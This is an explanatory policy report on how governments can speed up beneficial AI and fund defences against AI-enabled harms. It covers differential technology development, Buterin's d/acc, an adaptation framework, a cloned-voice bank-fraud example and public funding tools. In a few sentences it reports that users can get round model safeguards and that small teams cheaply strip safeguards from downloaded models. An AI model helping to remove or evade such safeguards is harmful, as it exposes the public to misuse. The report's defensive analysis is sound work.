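# Government strategies for accelerating beneficial AI and defences against AI-enabled harms

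## What does it mean for a government to steer AI toward benefit and defence?

Governments shape artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways besides regulating it. They fund research, buy software, grant permits for data centres, run hospitals and police forces, and decide which products firms may sell. A government steers AI toward benefit and defence when it uses these powers to speed up applications that serve the public, such as medical research, and to pay for protection against people who use the same technology for theft, espionage or physical harm. Defence here is mostly civilian, and includes securing hospital computers, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and checking suspicious bank payments.

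Most of the worry about AI, and much of the hope, concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a virology question and draft a letter, without a separate version for each job. Which models count as frontier changes over time, and abilities that only a few companies can offer this year may be free to download the next. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for benefit or harm. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's records system could help an engineer fix it or a thief exploit it.

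AI systems can now find security flaws in working software by the hundred and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office (2026), in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, reported on 12 October that two trials of frontier models had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across British government systems. It also announced work on how to respond when AI agents (programs that pursue multi-step tasks largely on their own) go wrong, because such incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments have planned for. In the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda from July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse, and that users could consistently get round the safeguards.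 They estimated that openly downloadable models were three to twelve months behind the frontier and recorded a steep rise in misuse, including cyberattacks.

### Four kinds of policy

General acceleration is policy that speeds up AI development as a whole, without favouring particular uses. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), signed in July, aims to speed up federal permits for AI data centres and the infrastructure that powers them, such as high-voltage transmission lines. Data centres run whatever their customers load onto them, so faster permits help cancer models, advertising systems and tools for writing fraudulent emails alike.

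A government can instead choose a particular use of AI and promote it. In September 2025 Trump ordered more AI research on childhood cancer. According to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in *HHS Doubles AI-Backed Childhood Cancer Research Funding*, the order raised the budget of a federal childhood cancer data programme from $50 million to $100 million, and the programme will bring in private partners to apply AI to the data. Axios, in *Trump orders $50M for AI in pediatric cancer research* (2025), pointed out that the same administration was cutting biomedical research spending and pausing grants. The larger budget therefore shows the administration's priorities, but not whether cancer research as a whole sped up, which depends partly on what the cuts removed.

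Building defences means paying for things that help prevent attacks and accidents or limit the damage they cause. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of Britain's critical infrastructure and wider economy.

The last option is to restrict harmful uses. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) quotes wording that covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person. Image generators in general remain legal, but companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide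 turnover, whichever is higher.

In practice governments mix these approaches. The British package that included the vulnerability centre also put another £60 million into a fund that invests in British AI companies, which is closer to general acceleration. The categories also partly overlap, since software that finds security flaws is a useful product, a defence and a potential weapon. The selective options all aim to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce risk come before those that increase it. Researchers call this differential technology development, and Vitalik Buterin has made it into a programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

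### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort what the loose phrase "building defences" might include. It starts from a causal chain with five links. Someone develops an AI capability; it diffuses, meaning various people get access to it; someone uses it in a way that could cause harm; an initial harm occurs; and that harm leads to a wider impact, such as deaths, lost money or damage to national security.

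A government or company can intervene at any link. Bernardi and colleagues call action on the first two links "capability-modifying". Examples are training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or releasing it in stages to a growing circle of users. Everything later in the chain they call adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation comes in three forms:

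- Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, by making it more difficult or more costly to attempt.
- Defence takes the harmful use as given and reduces the chance or extent of the initial harm.
- Remedy takes the initial harm as given and limits what follows from it.

Their "defence" is therefore narrower than the everyday meaning, and a government that says it is building defences may be doing any of the three. Some laws also act at more than one link. The EU's ban on nudification prohibits putting such a system on the market, which limits diffusion, and prohibits using one, which falls under avoidance.

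This scheme is modelled on climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

Their case for putting similar effort into AI adaptation rests on the weaknesses of controls at the source. One weakness is that training costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 language model took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If a rule applies to every model above a fixed level of ability, and the price of reaching that level keeps falling, the government ends up trying to supervise small firms and eventually private individuals. Safeguards can also be missing or removed. Some developers release models without them, small teams can cheaply strip them out of a downloaded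 model, and thieves may steal a model outright. Even a safeguard that holds can hinder legitimate users, because removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as terrorists.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add a more recent difficulty. Much regulation assumes that developers can learn what a model can do by testing it before release. But users can improve its performance afterwards by using more computing power on each answer, connecting it to other software, or giving it data the developer never had. In one example they cite, a small open model matched larger reasoning models through extra computing alone. They conclude that tests before release will miss some of what a model can do once others use it, and that resilience has to cover part of the gap. Most of these researchers work for Google DeepMind, which builds frontier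 models and has an interest in who bears the duties. They acknowledge that the underlying model still limits what any add-on can achieve, and that rules for models remain necessary. But they argue that as the general level of accessible ability rises, more people come within reach of a dangerous result, even if the maximum ability stays the same.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues treat it as a complement to controls on capabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and makes resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. It argues that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI resembles earlier technologies.

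### One case: fraud against a bank customer

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate their chain with spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors messages to trick a particular person. The chain applies equally well to bank fraud. Suppose a fraudster clones a bank employee's voice, has a language model write a script using details from a leaked customer list, and phones a retired teacher to say that her savings are in danger and she must move them to a "safe" account. The harmful use is the call. The initial harm is the first success of the fraudster's plan, when she authorises the payment. The impact is everything that follows, including her lost savings, perhaps unpaid rent, and money for the fraudster's next scam.

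Avoidance measures work before the victim's phone rings. Phone companies can block calls that display a false number, and firms that hold customer records can guard them better, so that fraudsters have no personal details to build a script from. Police and prosecutors can add a credible threat of punishment. An arrest comes after the theft, but it counts as avoidance because the prospect of arrest discourages attempts. The state could pay for investigators who can trace calls and payments across borders, and for work on a common standard that lets a phone verify who is calling.

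Once she has picked up, stopping the fraud depends on the bank and the customer herself. The bank can hold a large first payment to an unfamiliar account for some hours, or ask a relative she named in advance to confirm it. Phone makers can offer software that flags synthetic speech. Governments could fund research on detecting cloned voices, independent tests of whether detectors still work on the newest voice models, and campaigns that teach people to hang up and ring the bank themselves. Detectors need updating for each new generation of voice models, whereas a payment delay works whichever model the fraudster used, and also works against scams that don't use AI.

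If the money has left her account, the receiving bank can freeze it, police can trace it, and whoever the law makes liable can repay her. The state could fund victim support and a desk where banks and police act on reports within minutes. It also decides who bears the loss, which may matter more than the spending. A bank that must repay its customers has a stronger reason to check their payments, so compensating victims can also help prevent further fraud.

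The developer of the voice model could have acted earlier than any of them, for instance by refusing to clone a voice without the speaker's consent. But the fraudster could get around this by downloading a model without that rule.

### Where resilience work stands

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms, a definition that follows the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For example, an organisation resists cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It absorbs an attack by cutting off the infected part of its network while backup systems keep essential services running. It recovers by restoring its data from offline copies, and adapts by reporting the incident so that others can fix the same vulnerability.

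Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure whether they work. They note that this process can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. To speed up the process for AI, they advise governments to fund the measurement of AI capabilities and risks, set up incident reporting, and encourage companies to give defenders access to capable systems.

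Bengio and colleagues see resilience as an extra layer on top of the safeguards inside AI models and the risk management of the companies that build them. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, which means using several independent protections so that if one fails, the others still apply. They describe resilience efforts so far as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness against AI-related harm, and many of their examples come from older risks that did not involve AI. What works may also vary with a country's language, wealth and institutions, so a measure's success in one country is weak evidence that it will work in another.

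The funding was also small. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had awarded resilience grants of up to £200,000 each, for a total of £4 million. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint fund of $2 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues also list a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, but it covers other causes besides resilience, so it is unclear how much defenders will receive.

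Their evidence stops in December 2025, and some of the funding has grown since. The four security items in the Treasury's October 2026 announcement, for biosecurity, cyber defence, the vulnerability centre and the AI Security Institute, add up to £415 million, roughly a hundred times the institute's earlier resilience grants. This comparison slightly overstates the increase, because £120 million of the total goes to the institute, which spends heavily on testing models. The larger budget also doesn't change the finding that nobody has shown most of these measures to work.

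A promise of "resilience" is hard to check. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that the term could become an "empty buzzword", and builds on a framework that breaks resilience into indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For bank fraud, these might be the share of customers whose details have leaked, how long a bank takes to freeze a stolen payment, and how long it takes to change its checks after the first report of a new trick. A government could measure all three before it spends anything, and again two years later.

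## Where does the idea of speeding up defence first come from?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up defence in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about threats to humanity's survival. He began by arguing that government bans probably can't stop a technology that is feasible and very profitable, because there are too many independent states, their surveillance is limited, and a project that needs no rare materials or large factories is hard to police.

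For some technologies, a ban is good enough even if a few people break it. When most countries stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a few violators do limited damage. Bostrom contrasted this with a hypothetical case of tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, where a single breach could kill everyone. A ban on something that dangerous would have to work everywhere, and he doubted that any ban could.

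He thought governments could influence how quickly different technologies arrive and in what order. He coined the term "differential technological development" for a policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, this meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. The aim is to shorten or avoid the period in which many people can attack and nobody can yet defend.

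By the same reasoning, Bostrom wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) sooner rather than later. He expected it to speed up the design of defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He wrote that superintelligence had its own dangers, but that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway. Bostrom's Oxford colleague Sandberg reports in the chapter *Differential Technology Development* that AI safety researchers still dispute this argument. So the principle doesn't settle whether to hurry AI, because the answer depends on which dangers are worse and which come first.

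Bostrom was also comfortable with concentrated power. His paper lists surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it helps states enforce rules. He also wrote that a coalition of states might have to use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to regulate a technology capable of destroying the biosphere. Later advocates of speeding up defence disagreed with him about concentrated power.

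### Three ways to make a technology less dangerous

People acted on this logic long before anyone named it. Sandberg's earliest example is the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. Its followers hoped to make aggressive war impractical, so they tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege.

As a theory, though, the idea stayed within a small community for two decades, until a mostly Oxford-based group wrote it up for policy researchers. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) start by observing that the academic field of "responsible innovation", which studies how to steer research toward socially good ends, had mostly examined one technology at a time. But one technology can change the risk of another, so a funder can also look across a whole portfolio and ask which parts should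 come first.

In an online summary, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Sandberg, one of those colleagues, gives examples in his chapter.

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture equipment does when engineers fit it to a fossil fuel power plant.
- A defensive technology lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology. Sandberg's example is car safety, including seat belts, crumple zones and airbags.
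- A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. In the car example, an airbag is part of the car and could just as well count as a safety technology. The categories are easier to separate in the cloned-voice bank fraud. A consent rule built into the voice model is a safety technology, and a detector on the victim's phone is defensive. A service that offers only invented voices would be a substitute, at least for customers who just need a narrator. For a government, the practical difference is who has to cooperate. Safety features depend on the developer of the risky technology, while a phone company can install a detector whatever the developer does.

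The main precedent for speeding up defence is low-emission energy. Sandberg describes how the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings bring it down to about 11% of the original. Early research was expensive and early panels could not compete with fossil fuels, but each purchase added to the total volume and so helped lower the price. Public money and persistent interest therefore made cheap clean power arrive sooner.

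This is good evidence that governments can change the timing of a technology, but solar power was an easy case in two respects. Customers already wanted electricity, so private demand could take over once the price fell. Far fewer people will pay for equipment that might stop a pandemic that hasn't happened. Fossil fuels also do their damage gradually, so a late substitute still helps. The first version of the paper argues more generally that the approach can be useful even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. But if a vaccine against an engineered virus comes a year late, most of the deaths it could have prevented may already have happened.

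### What has to be true for this to work

Sandbrink and colleagues name two conditions. Someone must be able to anticipate a technology's effects, or at least identify them early, and someone must be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable". The first condition is more contested because so many technologies are dual-use.

According to Sandberg, money speeds up a technology most in fields that few researchers have studied and where engineers can improve a standard technical core that already exists. It works less well when a solution needs entirely new tools. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but he considers them bad models because each grew out of an arms race and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

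He also argues that promoting a protective technology is easier than stopping a dangerous one. Suppose twenty laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful project is worth doing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Stopping the project requires every laboratory to refrain, which becomes less likely as more laboratories join the field. A useful project needs only one willing funder, so a better method of screening DNA orders can still be developed if most funders mistakenly turn it down. A single government can therefore promote protective technology without waiting for a treaty.

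Speeding up research is also politically easier than banning it, because researchers welcome new grants and resist cuts to their field. But Sandberg warns that the approach fails when people see it as a fight over a fixed budget. A health ministry that pays for pandemic sensors by closing a cancer programme will meet the same resistance as one that only makes cuts.

The paper's claims became more modest before publication. In October 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues presented differential technology development as a "principle" of responsible innovation. The December 2023 revision described it as one way to generate options, which officials should then assess more broadly, and not as a substitute for wider governance. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version, renamed the approach. All versions keep both halves of Bostrom's proposal. They recommend advancing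 protective technologies and say that delaying or halting risky ones may help.

### Buterin's d/acc

The idea reached a much larger audience through Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared database that no single company controls). His *My techno-optimism* (2023) responded to a manifesto that the investor Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier, which called for more enthusiasm about technology and about markets as the way to build it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favours accelerating technology in general, was gaining followers at the same time. Buterin summarises e/acc as an appreciation of how much good technological progress has done and a desire to speed it up so that the benefits arrive sooner.

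Buterin agrees with much of this. He notes that life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars look small on a chart of it, and he thinks the US drug regulator causes deaths by approving treatments too slowly. But he thinks the direction of progress matters, and he doesn't believe that the pursuit of profit automatically selects the technologies people need most. He also objects to e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks requires trusting that the dominant power will be on the right side of most conflicts. And he regards AI as a possible exception to the good record of past inventions, because it may be a new kind of mind rather than another tool.

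In a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin used a cartoon to explain how his view differs from accelerationism. The accelerationist sees one road, with a bright castle ahead and a bear behind, so the only mistake is to slow down. In Buterin's version, the bear is still there but the road forks, and one branch leads to a dark castle, so it is dangerous both to stand still and to run without looking.

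He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He told effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) that d/acc was a rebranding of the earlier idea of differential technology development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

Buterin sorts defence into four domains, two of which concern the physical world. At the large scale, he cares more about infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis than about missile shields, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war. At the small scale, which in practice means biology, he wants clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local facilities can make from open-source instructions. In his ideal system, people worldwide could get a targeted vaccine within a month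 of a pandemic's start.

The other two domains concern information, and Buterin separates them by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where agreement is easy, such as someone breaking into a computer. His examples include secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems and alternatives to passwords. "Info-defense" covers cases where agreement is harder, such as someone spreading a disputed claim. Here he likes Community Notes, the feature on Twitter (now X) that adds a correction to a post when users from different political camps approve the correction. He concedes that he is stretching the word "defence", because some of these tools help well-meaning people reach agreement rather than repel an attacker.

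#### Why he ties defence to decentralisation

Switzerland is his main example. Its cantons hold much of the power, and referendums settle major questions. He attributes the survival of this system partly to skilful politics and partly to the country's mountains. Where attack is easy, as on the Eurasian steppe, he expects people to accept a strong ruler in exchange for protection.

He applies the same reasoning to policy, arguing that good defences reduce the demand for coercion. Secure computers give police less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers, and getting vaccines quickly gives governments less reason to restrict people's movements.

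The mechanism is plausible, but a few well-chosen regions don't show that it holds in general. Being hard to conquer also protects bad rulers, and Buterin notes elsewhere in the essay that places beyond the reach of a distant government can fall to local strongmen who steal and oppress.

#### Dropping one of the three parts

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, defends the combination by asking what happens without each part.

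Without "defensive", d/acc is roughly a decentralised version of e/acc, in which everyone gets powerful tools. Buterin grants that this may prevent one group from taking over. But if the tools favour attackers, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe until someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. Spreading AI widely also doesn't prevent humans as a whole from losing power to it.

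Dropping "decentralised" means trusting a central authority to keep everyone safe. Buterin's extreme example is a world where everyone wears a tag that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. The scenario comes from a later paper by Bostrom, so the two men who did most to spread the idea disagree sharply on this question. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He argues from the pandemic that government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous may have caused it, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that vaccine mandates led to a political backlash. The first example is unproven, and Buterin presents it only as a possibility. The other two are examples of errors and overreach, which a central body can commit even with good intentions.

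Some people reject acceleration and try to slow technology down in general. Buterin thinks this gives up enormous benefits, and that it can't last because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked for a time in some cases, such as limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

History offers more support for restraint than Buterin suggests. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that societies have given up or restricted asbestos, the pesticide DDT and ozone-destroying chemicals, although whole industries profited from such products. Sandberg surveyed bans and found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes the decision, though none worked completely. The case for relying on defence is therefore strongest for technologies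 that are cheap, popular and easy to hide. Buterin later accepted that defence might not arrive in time if AI advanced very fast, and in 2025 he added proposals on legal liability and an emergency cut in computing power.

### Can a programme that distrusts the centre live on public money?

Many d/acc projects have no obvious way to cover their costs. A company usually earns money from a technology by controlling it, through a patent, a secret design or a platform that customers can't easily leave. Buterin wants as few such controls as possible. In 2025 he acknowledged that this "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", and that the leading projects in most of his favoured fields were proprietary. He concluded that d/acc needs strong funding for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay.

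He takes two criticisms of such funding seriously. Governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed central planning, and funders often reward what sounds good or favour insiders. In response, he wants to change how funders choose projects. Under quadratic funding, which he helped to develop, members of the public donate to projects and a central pool tops up the donations, so no official decides which projects get funded. In the standard formula, a project receives in total the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, which makes broad support count for far more than one rich backer. A project that gets $1 from each of a hundred people is due $10,000, while one that gets $100 from a single person is due $100.

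The method can turn into a popularity contest, in which visible apps do well and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors to make small comparisons, such as which of two components contributed more to a project. Competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of comparisons the jurors never see, and the scheme favours the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

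But these mechanisms only divide up money that someone still has to provide. Buterin looks mainly to the cryptocurrency community. Balvi, a fund that supports work on air quality, vaccines and disease detection and requires its projects to be open source, got its money from a windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021. A country can't plan its pandemic defences around windfalls. Taxation is the dependable alternative, but it is one of the most centralised forms of funding.

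Buterin sees a role for the state. He credits governments, along with companies and engineers, with making solar power cheap, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, with the recovery of the ozone layer. He tells libertarians that d/acc allows for government intervention now, at least if changing the culture doesn't work, to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. A government could follow his principles fairly well by paying for an open-source vaccine design that any qualified factory may use, or for air sensors whose owners keep control of the data. The state would fund the technology without controlling access to it, although officials would still choose which vaccine and which sensor to fund.

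Nielsen admired the 2023 essay but thought it didn't explain how exactly the market should change if the pursuit of profit pushes technology in the wrong direction. A carbon price is one answer for the climate, but he found no equivalent in d/acc. He called the essay's appeal "largely a values-based argument" about goods that markets undersupply. He noted that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin's later proposals on funding and liability partly answer Nielsen's question, but they include no price or budget for defence.

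Nielsen also doubts that open-source technology decentralises power as much as Buterin hopes. Anyone may modify an open-source web browser, but very few people have the skill and time, so control stays with those who make the tools. If he is right, a government that pays for open software won't spread power very far by that alone. It may also have to pay people to inspect and adapt the software for everyone else.

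The idea nevertheless spread quickly, partly because it appealed to both sides of the AI debate. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought the 2023 essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account devoted to the danger of AI killing everyone had ever shared approvingly. Buterin explained that he took seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that trying to prevent this might produce a totalitarian world government.

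Matt Clifford co-led the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted in 2023, and co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses. He called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". In 2024 Entrepreneur First launched a defensive acceleration programme called def/acc. Participants received living expenses for twelve weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas, and in return Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It then spent twelve weeks helping the companies raise money from other investors.

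That model suits defences that somebody will buy, such as security software for banks. It does little for a free vaccine design or clean air in public buildings, which are closer to what Buterin had in mind. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic that defence will work in every area that matters, but it still lists as an open question how governments could speed up defensive technology without developing it themselves.

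Governments that pay for defence do not necessarily share Buterin's politics. Britain's new vulnerability centre is defensive in his sense, but a finance ministry chose and funded it. That is closer to what Sandbrink and colleagues had in mind when they addressed their work to government research funders.

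## Why would markets underfund this work, and which funding tools can a government use?

Buterin's conclusion that d/acc needs strong funding for public goods follows a standard argument in economics. People can use public goods without paying, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. For example, a company that provided early warning of an epidemic couldn't charge most of the people it protected, so it has little reason to provide the warning, even if those people would together be willing to pay for it.

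Suppose 10,000 organisations, most of them small firms, schools and clinics, use a free piece of software with a security flaw. Each faces a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that costs £50,000, so its expected loss is £50 a year. A fix costs £100,000. A clinic that paid for it alone would need 2,000 years to recover the money. But the organisations' combined expected loss is £500,000 a year, so the fix would pay for itself in under eleven weeks. If they split the bill equally, each would pay £10 and could expect to be £40 better off after a year. However, an organisation that keeps its £10 still gets the fix if the others pay, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

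Externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker, make the problem worse. If the clinic leaves the flaw open, criminals may use its computers to attack somebody else, and the clinic doesn't pay for that damage. The £50 therefore understates what the flaw costs society.

### Projects that nobody has a reason to build

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to AI in *Preparing for Launch* (2025). It argues that some benefits of AI will come late because nobody can make much money from them. For example, companies have little reason to automate the checking of published studies or to investigate a treatment they can't patent. IFP also argues that companies have too little reason to prevent some risks. A model's developer wants to avoid a scandal but would bear only a small part of the cost of a pandemic or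 a long power cut.

Public money can also affect the order in which AI capabilities arrive. AI improves fastest where there is plenty of training data and few physical obstacles, so a government that pays for a dataset can bring a particular use forward. IFP wants governments to do this for humanitarian purposes as well as for defence, and faults the original version of differential technology development for considering only the risks of new technologies. It cites a list of medical technologies, including a malaria vaccine and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that would save around 3.6 million lives a year.

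IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects projects that meet this description. One of them, The Great Refactor, resembles the example of the shared flaw. It would use AI to harden widely used open-source code against memory-safety exploits, in which an attacker reads or overwrites memory that a program should never access. Another project is a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of which kill bacteria), which would help AI models design new antibiotics. Every laboratory could use the data, so no single laboratory wants to pay for it.

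In a later call for proposals, IFP described what had happened to the first sixteen. The Great Refactor had attracted grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders for one of its authors to explore setting up a nonprofit. A proposal for a new kind of research laboratory had inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation, a large US research funder. This suggests that funders like the ideas, but it doesn't yet show that any of the projects work.

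### What companies already pay for

Companies do fund some defences. If one of the 10,000 organisations were a bank that expected to lose £300,000 a year through the flaw, it would buy the fix itself and the rest would get it free. In practice, Google's security agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program, that only attackers had known about, and IFP reports that the warning allowed defenders to patch it in time. Philanthropists also pay for public goods. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is far larger than most government programmes in this field, though it is only partly for resilience.

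*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, tries to separate the problems companies will solve from those they won't. Companies will fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a car that crashes, because customers complain and courts award damages. According to the memo, they are likely to spend too little on understanding the unexpected abilities of large models, since this research is expensive and earns little in the short term. They are also likely to leave gaps in protecting AI infrastructure against hostile states, because that work takes years and requires several companies to coordinate. When many AI agents interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has a strong reason to prevent such failures.

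The economic argument therefore supports public money for particular gaps. A government has to find those gaps, and it can fail to do so in several ways.

Officials may fund the wrong projects. They often know less about a technology than the people selling it, and ministers like projects they can announce. Useful research can also be hard to predict. In IFP's account of AI's history, today's AI chips descend from video game processors, and Google's work on search led to the transformer, the design behind almost all frontier models. A planner who wanted better language models would probably have funded neither. Officials can also fund work too early. In 2025 IFP thought it would be extremely expensive to prove mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure, but that better AI models might suddenly make this affordable. In such cases it recommends tracking what models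 can do and speeding up government purchasing in the meantime.

Suppliers may steer a programme toward their own interests, a problem known as capture. For example, a security company that helps write a tender can tailor the requirements to its own product. The risk is greater in AI because a few companies hold the strongest models and employ many of the people who understand them.

Even a well-chosen project may not need public money. Economists use the term additionality for the part of a result that would not have happened without public funding. Suppose a government gives £1 million to each of ten projects, all ten succeed, and six would have gone ahead anyway. The funding caused only four of the ten successes, at a cost of £2.5 million each.

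Britain's Sovereign AI fund has backed companies that may not have needed public money. Its first investments included Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). In July the fund joined a funding round worth at least £100 million for the chip designer OLIX. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* describes OLIX as already worth more than $1 billion. OLIX could probably have raised the money elsewhere, but the state may have had other reasons to invest, such as a share of the profits or some influence over where the company grows. CMS, an international law firm, doubts that the influence will last, because founders may take the support and then move to the United States.

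### Paying for the work

Research grants pay people to try something, and the state loses the money if it fails. Grants therefore suit early questions, where nobody can yet describe the product they want. A funder can limit its losses by paying in stages. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is setting up two AI laboratories with up to £60 million. UKRI says each will get about £8 million at first and the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. If both failed that assessment, the state would have spent about £16 million instead of £60 million.

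Grants are usually criticised for being slow. IFP writes that American researchers wait up to 20 months for a decision, and that lead researchers spend almost half their time on grant-related paperwork. By the time money arrives to study a weakness in one AI model, the developer may have replaced that model twice. The Federation of American Scientists recommends small, quick grants for this reason. It cites a similar, earlier programme at the National Science Foundation, in which more than 10% of projects had links to "transformative" results.

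ARPA-style programmes are named after the US military research agency now called DARPA. A programme manager gets a budget, a fixed term and an ambitious technical goal, then pays several teams to try different approaches and drops the ones that fall behind. The state still bears the risk of failure, but spreads it over several attempts and can stop early. This suits a problem that looks solvable but has no customer yet, particularly if it needs several kinds of expertise. Much depends on the manager's judgement. Britain's version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), started with £800 million for five years. It will receive at least £1 billion more over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025).

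### Paying for the result

Competitors for a prize bear the risk, because the state pays only the winners. Prizes suit goals that judges can test objectively and that people might achieve in unexpected ways. DARPA used one to get software that finds and repairs security flaws. The main drawback is that a team needs money to compete, which excludes small companies and universities unless the organisers pay some of their costs. If they do, the state takes back part of the risk.

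An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a specification. It suits products that buyers can describe precisely but that have no dependable market, such as a vaccine for a disease of poor countries or a drug against a virus that nobody has released. The developer loses its investment if the research fails. The state risks writing the wrong specification and having to buy a product that meets it but isn't much use.

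To see how large the promise must be, suppose a medical countermeasure costs £200 million to develop and has a 20% chance of success. Ignoring production costs, the company breaks even when

0.2 × payment = £200 million,

so it needs a promise of £1 billion. The state's expected outlay is 0.2 × £1 billion, or £200 million, the same as the cost of paying for the research directly. On average, then, the commitment saves nothing, and it may cost more, because a company that could lose £200 million four times out of five will want compensation for the risk. If it insists on an expected profit of 10%, the promise rises to £1.1 billion.

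Promising £1 billion for success helps the state select better projects than offering a £200 million grant. Suppose the scientists privately think the chance of success is only 10%. They would accept the grant but turn down the promise, because they would need £2 billion to break even. The state also pays nothing for failures, which makes the policy easier to defend to taxpayers. But the company has to believe that a government several elections later will pay £1 billion for something that may look overpriced by then. Without a binding contract, the company would be foolish to start.

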